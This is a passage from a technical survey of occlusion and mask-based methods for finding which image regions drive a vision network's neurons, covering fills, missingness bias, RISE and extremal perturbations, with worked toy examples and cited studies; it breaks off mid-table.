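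Unlike a square patch, a bird-shaped grey hole still shows the bird's outline, which probably accounts for part of the 13.3%. The low figure for noise is ambiguous because noise may disrupt the classifier as well as remove the bird.

The occluder itself can also have a soft edge. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, the study of mouse visual cortex published in May 2026, used a bell-shaped occluder to avoid sharp boundaries. At a distance r from the centre, its strength is

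G(r) = exp(−r² / 2σ²), with σ = 4 pixels,

and the occluded pixel is (1 − G) × the original value + G × the average brightness within the occluder's window. Only the central pixel disappears completely. Four pixels away, 39% of the original contrast with the local average remains, and eight pixels away, 86% remains. The soft edge thus comes at the cost of incomplete removal, and a neuron that needs only a faint trace of the pattern may show little change.

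After rescaling the maps, the study kept regions with scores above 0.6. It found about six such regions per image, averaging 148 pixels each, in images of 68 × 270.

### Prediction difference analysis

Any single fill is somewhat arbitrary. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, therefore averaged the network's response over many possible fills. Their method, prediction difference analysis, builds on one that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008 for classifiers in general. It treats the pixels in a window w as unknown and asks what the classifier would predict on average, given everything else in the image:

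p(c | x without w) = Σ p(v | x without w) × p(c | x with v in w),

where c is the class and the sum runs over every possible content v of the window. This operation is called marginalisation. Suppose the surroundings make it 70% likely that the window contains grass and 30% likely that it contains a ball. If the classifier's probability for "dog" is 0.9 with grass and 0.5 with the ball, the marginalised probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

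A real window has too many possible contents to list, so the method draws samples. The simplest way is to copy the patch at the same position in other photographs. This gives realistic textures and needs no model, but it doesn't take the surroundings into account. A piece of street might land in the middle of a clear sky, with a hard seam on every side.

Zintgraf and colleagues obtained better samples by conditioning on the neighbouring pixels. They placed each 10×10 window inside a 14×14 patch, leaving a two-pixel border. A multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve, describes how the colour values in such patches vary together. The 288 values in the border then determine a distribution for the 300 values in the window. An earlier version of the work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), estimated the multivariate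 normal from about 25,000 ImageNet patches.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Place the window at one position and draw a sample for its contents, given the border.
2. Insert the sample into a copy of the image, run the network and record the output.
3. Repeat this for 10 samples and average the outputs.
4. Compare the average with the output on the original image, and add the difference to the score of every pixel in the window.
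5. Move the window by one pixel and start again. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that covered it.

For a class probability p, step 4 compares odds, p/(1 − p). The score, called the weight of evidence, is log₂ of the original odds minus log₂ of the marginalised odds. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the score is 2. A negative score means the window contained evidence against the class.

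A hidden neuron has an activation instead of a probability, so Zintgraf and colleagues used a plain difference:

AD(w) = a(x) − (1/S) × Σ a(x with vₛ in w), summed over s = 1 to S.

Here a is the neuron's activation and S is the number of samples. With one sample and a fixed fill, the formula gives the same drop that an ordinary discrepancy map records. The paper states the formula more generally, so the unknown values can also lie in a hidden layer. The result then shows how that layer affects a neuron in a later one.

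The method requires a lot of computation. A 10 × 10 pixel window has 218 × 218 = 47,524 positions on a 227 × 227 image, so drawing 10 samples at each position takes 475,240 passes through the network. Zhou's grid needs 5,329 passes. On GPUs of the time, one image took about 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference when they drew more than 10 samples.

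Conditional samples gave maps more concentrated on the object than samples from other photographs did. In a picture of a saxophone, for instance, the maps from unconditioned samples highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

Zintgraf and colleagues then mapped channels in the middle of GoogLeNet. They computed a map for every neuron in a channel and averaged the maps. Because the activation difference is linear, this gives the same result as mapping the channel's mean activation. They looked at the maps for a few photographs and judged that one channel depended mostly on the eyes of animals and another mostly on the background.

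Conditioning the fill on the surroundings also changes what the map measures. A region now gets a high score only if the network uses it and the surrounding pixels do not predict its content. Suppose a neuron responds to blue sky. If the occluder covers a patch in the middle of the sky, the sampled fill will also be blue, so the activation hardly changes and the map is nearly blank there. A grey fill would reveal the dependence. The better fill therefore depends on whether the experimenter wants to know which pixels the neuron uses or which pixels give it information that the rest of the image lacks.

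### Inpainting

Filling the window from a two-pixel border can continue a colour or a gradient across it, but not a face or a fence. Generative inpainting models, which are networks trained to fill holes in photographs, use much more of the image. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) found that maps based on the mean colour, blur or noise had more spurious marks than maps based on generative fills, possibly because the simpler fills trigger edge filters in the early layers. They also note that the quality of the generative model limits the quality of the results.

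Inpainting can fail by restoring what the experimenter meant to remove. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid part of a freight car with a 29-pixel square, their inpainting model completed the car. This will happen regularly, because a small sliding patch often leaves most of an object visible. The activation then stays high, and the map misses a region that may well have contributed to it.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found the same problem with LaMa, a more recent inpainting model. They used it to fill the regions hidden by LIME, an attribution method that hides random sets of irregular regions and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips except for slivers at its border, and LaMa rebuilt the fruit from these. Expanding the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips and sharply lowered the classifier's confidence.

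Lindl and colleagues measured the distance between filled and real images using their features in a classifier (lower is closer). The inpainting model LaMa scored 6.7, and filling with the mean colour scored 30.5. DeepFill, an older inpainting model of the kind that Agarwal and Nguyen used, scored 56.5, so a generative model does not always produce more natural images than a flat colour.

LaMa's maps were slightly less repeatable than those made with mean colour. Over ten runs per image, the rankings of the most important regions agreed at 0.85 for LaMa and 0.89 for mean colour, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa, compared with 4 with mean colour. If these runs used LIME's usual 1,000 samples, inpainting all 5,329 positions of Zhou's grid would add roughly 40 seconds per image, which is practical for a few neurons but not for a whole layer.

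### Patch size and stride

A small patch can locate a detail precisely but may leave enough of the pattern visible to keep the neuron active. A large patch produces a bigger drop in activation but a blurrier map. If a neuron depends on a detail d pixels wide, a patch of width w overlaps it at w + d − 1 positions along a row. A 5-pixel eye can therefore appear on the map as a spot 15 pixels wide with an 11-pixel patch, or 57 pixels wide with a 53-pixel patch. Prediction difference analysis widens the spot further because it spreads each score over the whole window. With a 10-pixel window, the same eye can affect the scores of 23 pixels in a row.

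Zintgraf and colleagues tried several window sizes and considered 10 pixels a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. To their surprise, replacing a single pixel measurably affected the classifier. In the 2016 version, single-pixel windows mainly highlighted the outlines of objects. The fill may partly explain this, because a pixel on an outline is harder to predict from its neighbours than one on a plain surface, so its replacement differs more from the original.

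The stride determines how densely the map samples the image. The 11-pixel patch completely covers the 5-pixel eye at 11 − 5 + 1 = 7 neighbouring positions, so a stride of up to 7 is certain to include one of them. A smaller stride gives a smoother map and locates the peak more precisely, but it cannot remove the blur that the patch adds. Separating two details that are close together requires a smaller patch.

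The fill also affects how much the map depends on patch size. Agarwal and Nguyen made maps with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels and compared every pair. The maps changed with patch size under both fills, but those made with inpainted patches resembled each other more than those made with grey patches on two of three similarity measures. The third measure showed no clear difference.

### Images unlike any in training

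The most general objection to occlusion is that photographs with grey squares in them are outside the training distribution, so the network's behaviour on them may have little to do with how it processes ordinary photographs. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that, with medical images, a drop may come from the unnatural input rather than from the importance of the removed pixels.

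Jain and colleagues blacked out 16×16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they hid more of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels had little to do with the original ones. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first, so the loss of evidence cannot be the main cause. They call this effect missingness bias.

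Using the mean colour, a random colour or random pixels instead produced similar results. Blur reduced the bias but still revealed the hidden content. The bias appeared at every patch size from 14 to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for very large patches, possibly because they have less total edge for the same hidden area. Sixteen 14-pixel squares hide the same area as one 56-pixel square but have four times the edge length.

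The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the regions it ranked highest agreed hardly more from colour to colour than random choices would. Agarwal and Nguyen found that about a fifth of LIME's grey-masked images were labelled jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly.

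These experiments hid many regions at once, whereas a sliding occluder hides only one. Zhou's 11-pixel patch covers about 0.2% of the image, so the bias is probably much smaller, though not necessarily zero. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel patch over 1,000 photographs and looked only at positions outside the object's bounding box. A grey patch changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted patch changed it by 0.04. Some of the change may occur because the network really uses the background, but the choice of fill alone more than doubled the background's apparent importance.

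These figures all concern class predictions, so they don't show how strongly the bias affects a neuron in a middle layer. The bias could affect such a neuron less, because a patch outside its receptive field cannot change its activation, or more, because the neuron may respond directly to the edges of the square.

Realistic fills can reduce the problem, and so can including masked images in training. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of each image blacked out, its predictions became much more stable under masking. But *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) argues that results from a retrained model may not apply to the model people actually use. This is a serious problem for studying neurons, because retraining can change what each channel detects.

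Vision transformers divide an image into separate pieces called tokens, so the experimenter can leave some out instead of filling them in. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoided the bias. An ordinary convolutional network doesn't allow this, because its filters need a complete grid.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that the bias is often superficial and can be corrected without retraining the model. They measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on original images. In one example, a model labels a brain scan "healthy" when irrelevant areas are masked, even though the tumour is still visible. They correct the bias by multiplying the model's class scores by a matrix and adding a constant to each, both fitted so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals.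 This consistently reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and often matched or outperformed more demanding methods.

The correction has two drawbacks for a neuron map. It adjusts the class scores at the end of the network but leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. It might also hide some of the real effect of losing evidence, because the fitting pulls predictions on masked images towards those on the original images.

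A neuron's activation is well defined for any image, natural or not, so an occlusion map correctly describes how the neuron responds to images with patches. But most people make the map to learn how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. The experimenter can partly test whether the conclusion carries over to those photographs.

### Repeating the map with other fills

The simplest test is to make the same map with two or three fills and compare the results. In the invented example below, a neuron has an activation of 10 on the original image, and the table shows how much the activation drops when the occluder covers each of four places.

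| Fill | Dog's ear | Dog's back | Fence | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 8 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Noise square | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Local average, soft edge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Covering the ear lowers the activation with every fill, so the neuron very likely depends on something there. Covering the fence raises the activation only with the grey square, which suggests that the neuron responds to the square's edges. Covering the dog's back causes the large drop only with noise, so the noise may be suppressing the neuron. To check this, the experimenter can put each patch on a plain background and see whether the neuron responds to the patch alone.

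When there are many maps, calculating their agreement is more practical than comparing them by eye. Jain and colleagues took the highest-scoring regions from two maps and divided the number of regions in both sets by the number in at least one. If two maps each have ten top regions and share five, the agreement is 5/15, or 0.33. Comparing this with the agreement between random selections shows whether the maps overlap more than they would by chance.

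The fills need different weaknesses, because similar fills can produce the same wrong result. Lindl and colleagues tried eight single-colour fills on a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black, the region's own average colour and the average of its neighbours. The plaster was not the most important region in any of the eight maps, but it was in the map made with LaMa. The classifier's gradients also suggested that the plaster mattered. A grey square, a soft-edged local average and an inpainted patch would be more informative than three shades of grey.

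## Finding the smallest region that keeps a neuron active

A sliding occluder hides one place at a time, so its map leaves out any effect that appears only when two places disappear together. Two toy neurons show how much this can matter. Both respond to faces, and both have an activation of 10 when the left and right eyes are visible. One of them, the either-eye neuron, stays active as long as it has one eye. The other, the both-eyes neuron, needs the pair. If L and R equal 1 when an eye is visible and 0 when it is not, the activations are

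either-eye neuron = 10 × max(L, R)

both-eyes neuron = max(0, 10L + 10R − 10).

Real networks can compute both formulas. Max pooling over two eye detectors gives the first, and a ReLU neuron with two weights of 10 and a bias of −10 gives the second.

| Visible | Either-eye neuron | Both-eyes neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 10 | 10 |
| Left eye only | 10 | 0 |
| Right eye only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither eye | 0 | 0 |

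Hiding one eye doesn't change the either-eye neuron's activation, so its occlusion map is blank even though the neuron responds only to eyes. Hiding either eye lowers the both-eyes neuron's activation by 10. The two drops add up to 20, twice the neuron's original activation, so we can't treat them as shares of the response.

Hiding the eyes together as well as separately tells the neurons apart. A simple measure of how two parts interact is

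a(both) − a(left only) − a(right only) + a(neither),

where a is the activation. It equals −10 for the either-eye neuron and +10 for the both-eyes neuron, and it would be 0 if each eye added its own fixed amount.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this kind of measure on a text classifier by planting invented words in the training data. These included two interchangeable words that each decided the label and two words that decided it only together. An index that averages the interaction over many combinations of the other words labelled the planted evidence with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for a Bayesian decomposition. The paper concludes that the test supports the index only for redundant words, not for words that work only in combination.

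In images, the number of combinations is the main obstacle. Zhou's grid of 5,329 occluder positions contains about 14.2 million pairs, and testing them all would take nearly four hours per photograph at a thousand images a second. Testing every triple or larger group is impractical, so researchers search for informative combinations instead.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is sufficient if the activation stays above a chosen threshold when the experimenter hides everything else. It is necessary if hiding that region alone lowers the activation below the threshold. Whether a region meets either definition also depends on what fills the hidden pixels.

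With a threshold of 5, each eye is sufficient but not necessary to activate the either-eye neuron, and necessary but not sufficient to activate the both-eyes neuron. The smallest preservation mask, which keeps a region and removes the rest, therefore contains one eye for the either-eye neuron and two for the both-eyes neuron. The smallest deletion mask, which removes a region to silence the neuron, contains two eyes for the either-eye neuron and one for the both-eyes neuron, so the two kinds of mask can differ even when both are correct.

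If uncovering more of the image never lowers the activation, every deletion mask must overlap every preservation mask. Otherwise the preserved region would remain visible after the deletion and keep the neuron active.

*Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) identifies the body of an English springer spaniel in a photograph as necessary for a classifier to assign the class, and the head as sufficient. Under a single threshold, these regions should overlap, because if the head alone is enough, the body is not necessary. The paper took the two regions from different attribution maps, each the best on a separate numerical criterion, so necessity and sufficiency are better understood here as matters of degree.

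An image may also contain more than one smallest region that keeps the neuron active. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reviews work on logical classifiers in which Darwiche and Hirth define a "complete reason" as all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the either-eye neuron, the complete reason is "the left eye or the right eye". A search that returns one mask finds only one of these eyes, and which one it finds may depend on chance.

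### Removing segments one at a time

The simplest search starts with the whole image and repeatedly removes the part that matters least. Zhou and colleagues divided a photograph into segments. At each step, they tried removing each remaining segment and kept the removal that least lowered the score of the correct scene category. They continued until the network misclassified the image, and they call the result a minimal image representation. They removed segments by editing the differences between neighbouring pixels, a standard technique in computer graphics, rather than by pasting in a patch.

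They then repeated the search with segments that people had drawn around objects in the SUN database. The percentages measure how often an object remained in the minimal images of a scene category.

| Scene | Objects that survived most often |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
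| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

These images preserve a class score rather than a neuron's activation. The bed survived in 87% of bedrooms, which shows that Places-CNN relies heavily on beds to recognise bedrooms and led Zhou and colleagues to look for object detectors among its hidden units. This result does not show that any particular unit detects beds. It also does not show that the bed was necessary in all of those bedrooms, because a different order of removal might have left another set of objects sufficient for recognising the scene.

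Greedy removal takes little compute, since an image with 30 segments needs at most 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 passes through the network. However, it can miss the smallest region. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 when segments B and C are both visible, and 9 when segment A is visible without that pair. The experimenter wants to keep the activation above 8. Removing A first leaves the activation at 10, while removing B or C first lowers it to 9, so the search removes A. It then cannot remove B or C and stops with two segments, although A alone would have kept the activation at 9.

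### Averaging over random masks

Another approach is to hide many random combinations and average the results. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks, the estimate is

S(p) ≈ 1/(N × E[M]) × Σ f(x × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p), summed over i = 1 to N.

Here f is the output to explain, Mᵢ(p) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel p visible and 0 if it hides p, and E[M] is the average value of a mask. Each mask adds the output for its masked image to the score of every pixel it shows, and the division turns the total into an average.

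Petsiuk and colleagues made each mask by drawing a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones with equal probability, enlarging it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cropping it at a random offset. They did not hide pixels independently, partly because slight pixel changes can drastically alter a network's output. Smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges but produces values between 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that a pixel's score equals the average output with that pixel visible only if we ignore those intermediate values.

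For the toy neurons, suppose each eye is visible in half of the masks, independently of the other. When the left eye is visible, the either-eye neuron always has an activation of 10, and the both-eyes neuron has an activation of 10 half the time. Whether a background pixel is visible is unrelated to whether the eyes are, so its score is the neuron's average activation over all masks.

| RISE score | Either-eye neuron | Both-eyes neuron |
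|---|---|---|
| Pixel on an eye | 10 | 5 |
| Background pixel | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 2.5 | 2.5 |

RISE therefore finds the redundant eyes that a single occluder misses. But the eyes stand out by the same amount for both neurons, so rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 makes the maps identical. Averaging shows that the eyes matter, but not whether one is enough. Redundancy also weakens the signal. With five interchangeable parts instead of two, each part would stand out from the background by only about 0.3.

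Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on class scores and on the probabilities of words in image captions, not on hidden neurons. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, while the sliding window they compared it with, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, needs 441. On ResNet-50, RISE outscored the sliding window 0.727 to 0.662 in a test that restores pixels in order of importance. Some RISE maps still had noisy backgrounds, especially when the objects varied in size, partly because the method samples only some of the possible masks.

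The grid would need adjusting for a neuron with a small receptive field. A 7×7 grid on a 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide, and only about three fit across a field of 99 pixels. Hiding half of the field may also leave the neuron inactive in most masks. A neuron that needs five separate cells to be visible at once would be active in about one mask in 32.

### Optimising a mask

Instead of sampling masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for a good one with gradients. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. In contrast to the occluder's mask in the previous section, 1 means that the pixel stays and 0 means that the fill replaces it. If Φ(x; m) is the masked image and f is the class score, the deletion mask minimises

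λ × Σ(1 − m) + f(Φ(x; m)),

and the preservation mask minimises

λ × Σm − f(Φ(x; m)).

The sums run over all pixels. The deletion formula favors a low score and penalizes each pixel removed, while the preservation formula favors a high score and penalizes each pixel kept. The constant λ sets the penalty per pixel. One backward pass through the network computes how a small change at each point of the mask would alter the score, so the search can adjust the whole mask at once. Fong and Vedaldi ran the search for 300 steps.

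The starting mask matters when evidence is redundant. If both eyes are fully visible, fading one slightly does not change the either-eye neuron's activation, so the gradient does not favour hiding either. Fong and Vedaldi started from the smallest centred circle whose removal lowered the score 99% as much as blurring the whole image would. If this circle covers both eyes, restoring either one raises the activation, so the search can uncover the rest of the face while keeping the eyes hidden.

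A mask with a free value at every pixel can lower the score without hiding the object. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so if the mask's change to each one lowers the activation by 0.0002, the total drop is about 10. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give this accumulation of tiny effects as one reason for adversarial examples, which are images with barely visible changes that drastically alter a network's output. The formula rewards any mask that lowers the score, so optimisation readily finds such patterns.

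In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask produced structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and produced sharp artificial marks in the sky. Constant colours and noise caused these artifacts more easily than blur, because they let the mask create strong contrasts.

To fix this, they restricted the mask and made its effect depend less on exact pixel positions. They optimised a 28×28 mask, enlarged it eightfold and blurred it. They also penalised differences between neighbouring mask values and randomly shifted the mask by up to three pixels during the search. These shifts disrupt adversarial patterns that rely on precise alignment, but a mask that hides an eye still works.

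To check the result, they turned the learned masks into simple shapes and applied them to 5,000 images with three fills: blur, a constant colour and noise. The class scores fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. The masks are therefore unlikely to have worked mainly through a peculiarity of blur.

The masks also revealed an unexpected association between spoons and the label "chocolate sauce". In one picture that the network gave this label, the deletion mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each object by hand and found that blurring the spoon lowered the label's score more. Spoons appeared to be more common than jars in the training images of that class.

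### Extremal perturbations

The 2017 formula adds together a response, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. A different λ gives a different mask, and nothing in the formula determines which is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area in advance. For a chosen fraction a of the image, they look for

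mₐ = the smooth mask of area a that maximises f(m ⊗ x),

where m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. They repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest one that reaches a chosen response f₀:

a* = min{a : f(mₐ ⊗ x) ≥ f₀}.

The mask at a* is the extremal perturbation. The threshold f₀ can be the response to the original image or a fraction of it, so a result can be read as, for example, "this tenth of the image is enough for 90% of the activation".

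To enforce the target area a, the method sorts the mask's values from smallest to largest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the share of ones is a. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a mask has five pixels with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and the target area is 40%. The method compares the sorted values 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0.34.

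| Sorted mask | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The penalty is 0.34, even though the values add up to the required total of 2. A penalty on the total alone would be zero for this grey mask, but the sorted version pushes each pixel towards fully visible or fully hidden. Sorting ignores position, so the penalty doesn't restrict where the visible pixels go. The penalty also has a weight, which Fong and colleagues raise during the search, but it only needs to be large enough to keep the area at the required size.

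Smoothness comes from the way they construct the mask. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, which turns the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. No pixel is fully visible any more. Max-convolution takes the largest weighted neighbour instead:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) × m̄(v),

where m̄ is the rough mask and k is a bump with a height of 1. With a bump of ½, 1, ½, the same row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. The peak stays at 1, and the mask can never change more steeply than the bump, which rules out the fine speckle of an adversarial pattern. Only one neighbour determines each maximum, so during optimisation they use a softened maximum that lets the others contribute.

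In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the area and blurring the rest gave a higher class score than the whole image. Deleting about 20% lowered the score roughly as much as blurring everything. The higher score may have come from blurring surroundings that contained evidence against "porcupine". But the search also picks the highest-scoring mask from a vast number of candidates, so part of the gain could come from a lucky combination of shape and blur. We can't tell from one image how often a small region scores higher than the whole image.

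The score usually rose as the mask grew. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, it never fell as the area increased, among areas below a*, the smallest area found to keep the neuron active. Fong and colleagues tested only six areas by default (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), so a reported a* of 20% means that 20% was enough and 10% was not. Each area requires a separate 1,600-step search.

They say that an extremal mask also shows that no smaller mask reaches the activation threshold f₀. This holds only for masks in the smooth family, and only if the search found the mask that activates the neuron most at each size, which gradient methods do not guarantee.

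Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid search, which maximises the response to the visible region minus the response to the rest of the image. For both toy neurons, a mask that shows one eye scores 0 and a mask that shows both scores 10, so the search returns both eyes each time. The result includes every relevant part, but only separate preservation and deletion masks show whether one eye is enough to activate the neuron.

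Later work on explaining class predictions has changed how the masks are made. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) trains a small network that takes the desired area as an input and outputs the mask. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses the 2017 approach with a new objective and smoothness penalty that allow more detailed masks, and extends it to text.

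### Masking channels instead of pixels

The same search can run inside the network. Fong and colleagues multiplied each of the 528 channels in a middle layer of GoogLeNet by its own mask value and looked for the fewest channels that preserved the class score. In one example, 25 were enough. They also averaged the masks over all images of a class to find the channels that mattered most for it.

*DD-CAM* (2026) uses delta debugging to look for a minimal sufficient set of channels in the last convolutional layer. Programmers use delta debugging to cut a failing input down to the part that causes the failure. *DD-CAM* stores the layer's feature maps and reruns only the layers above them, so each test takes much less computation than a full pass.

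A channel mask shows which learned filters the output depends on, but not where the evidence lies in the image or what it looks like. Fong and colleagues had to interpret the selected channels by synthesising images from them. The published searches again preserve the score for a class, though they could instead preserve the activation of a neuron in a later layer.

### Applying the search to hidden neurons

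The formulas for RISE and for optimised masks work with any number the network computes, and Fong and colleagues state that f may be an intermediate activation. But all the pixel searches described so far measured class scores or, in a few RISE examples, caption words. Their percentages therefore don't directly measure how much of an image is needed to keep a hidden neuron active.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, did run a deletion search on hidden neurons. They studied the values that enter the final classification layer, which in ResNet-50 are 2,048 channel averages. For each neuron and class, they set a threshold at the lowest activation among the training images where that neuron had helped to determine the prediction. (For neurons with negative values, they reversed the test.)

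The researchers used a gradient-based attribution map to decide where to look. They drew boxes around its strongest areas, blurred them and checked whether the activation crossed the threshold. If it did not, they included weaker areas and tried again. If that also failed, they repeated the search with a second attribution method.

On 100 images per network, the search succeeded for 116 of 129 neuron–image pairs in ResNet-50 and 274 of 276 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The median blurred area was 46% of the image in ResNet-50 and 24% in the transformer. Geng and colleagues accepted the first boxes that worked and did not try to shrink them, so these regions were not minimized. A neuron that started just above its threshold could also pass the test when its activation fell only slightly.

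For comparison, boxes of similar size in random places succeeded for 105 of the 129 pairs in ResNet-50, with a median area of 61%. The attribution map helped, but blurring half of a photograph often switches off one of these neurons wherever the blur falls, so a success at that size is weak evidence about what the neuron detects.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, optimise preservation masks for whole internal representations as well as for class probabilities. Their targets include a vector that summarises the image and the set of vectors that describe its patches. They minimise the squared distance between the representations of the original and masked images, plus a penalty for the area kept. Applied to a neuron, this objective would penalise a mask that doubles the response, whereas extremal perturbations would reward it.

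Trędowicz and colleagues ran the search five times per image with different random seeds. The resulting masks correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 within a network, but only at 0.27 to 0.33 between a transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the regions depend strongly on the network. Within one network, the visible areas of two runs shared only about 52% to 62% of their combined area, as one might expect if many images have several sufficient regions. They caution that a mask is sufficient only with their particular fill, a mixture of blur and a distorted copy of the image. Their targets are vectors with many components, so a region that preserves the vector may be much larger than the region that keeps a single neuron active.

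Other recent studies test hidden units without searching for a minimum:

- *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs a target patch, its 3×3 neighbourhood, and random regions for comparison. It records the activation of a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses a layer's activations as a set of features of which few are active at once.
- *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds patches to a blank image and finds that a feature recovers faster when attribution scores set the order than when the feature's own activation at each patch does.
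- *LINE* (2026) uses a generative model to erase one object from a scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train took the activation of two ResNet-50 neurons close to zero, so in those pictures the object was necessary.

When running an extremal search on a single convolutional neuron, the experimenter should read the neuron's value before ReLU. If a mask silences the neuron, the gradient after ReLU is zero and the search cannot continue. The mask's area should be set as a share of the neuron's theoretical receptive field rather than of the image. In AlexNet, a conv3 neuron's field covers about 19% of a 227×227-pixel image, so a mask that keeps 20% of the image could contain the whole field and fail to show which part of it activates the neuron.

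Because an image may contain more than one region sufficient to activate the neuron, the experimenter can hide the first one found and search what remains, repeating this until nothing left reaches the threshold. A second search finds the other eye for the neuron that responds to either eye, but fails immediately for the neuron that needs both, because the first region already contained both eyes.

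## Showing and naming the pattern that activates a neuron

To name the pattern that activates a neuron, a person or another model has to compare the regions that affect it in many photographs.

### Cropping the top images

The experimenter slides an occluder over each top image to make a discrepancy map, keeps the pixels where the neuron's activation drops by at least, say, half the map's maximum, and darkens the rest. The experimenter then crops each image to a small tile around the remaining pixels. A sheet of these tiles quickly shows whether they all contain, for example, a lampshade.

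The threshold affects how much of the image the viewer sees. If it is strict, only a dog's eye may remain, which looks like a dark circle, even if the neuron also needs the surrounding fur to activate. A looser threshold leaves the lawn visible, and the viewer may name the scene instead. Darkening the surroundings rather than deleting them helps people recognise a blurry patch, but also makes them more likely to name the whole dog when the neuron depends on its ear.

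Centring each crop on the peak of its map makes the crops easier to compare, because the pattern then appears in the same place on every tile. Centring on the neuron's position instead shows whether the pattern tends to lie to one side of the neuron. Using the same crop width throughout also helps, because stretching every crop to fill its tile hides the size of the pattern. A channel that responds only to small wheels would then look like a detector for wheels of any size.

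Making a separate occlusion map for every tile would take up to 82 million passes through the network, given 60 images for each of the 256 units in pool5 and Zhou's grid of occluder positions. Zhou and colleagues instead combined each unit's averaged receptive field with its feature maps, and kept the regions of each image where the unit's activation was above a threshold. In their segmented images, the size of the field therefore comes from occlusion, and its location in each photograph comes from the activations.

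### Enlarging the activation map

Many researchers enlarge the channel's feature map to the size of the image and keep the parts of the image where the activation is high, without using occlusion. This takes one forward pass per image and covers every channel in the layer.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, use this method to illustrate circuits, which are sets of connected channels in successive layers. They enlarge the feature map, blur it to suppress noise and apply a threshold. They then crop the image to a box around the largest connected region and darken the less active parts. Their diagrams show each channel as four such crops from its top ten images.

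However, an activation map shows where the active neurons are, not which pixels activated them. For example, a simplified detector for a pair of eyes responds to two bright spots with a gap between them. Its kernel is five pixels wide, with weights 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 and a bias of −1, so it responds only when both spots are present. The table shows its response to a row of nine pixels, and how the active neuron's output changes when a black patch covers each pixel in turn.

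| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
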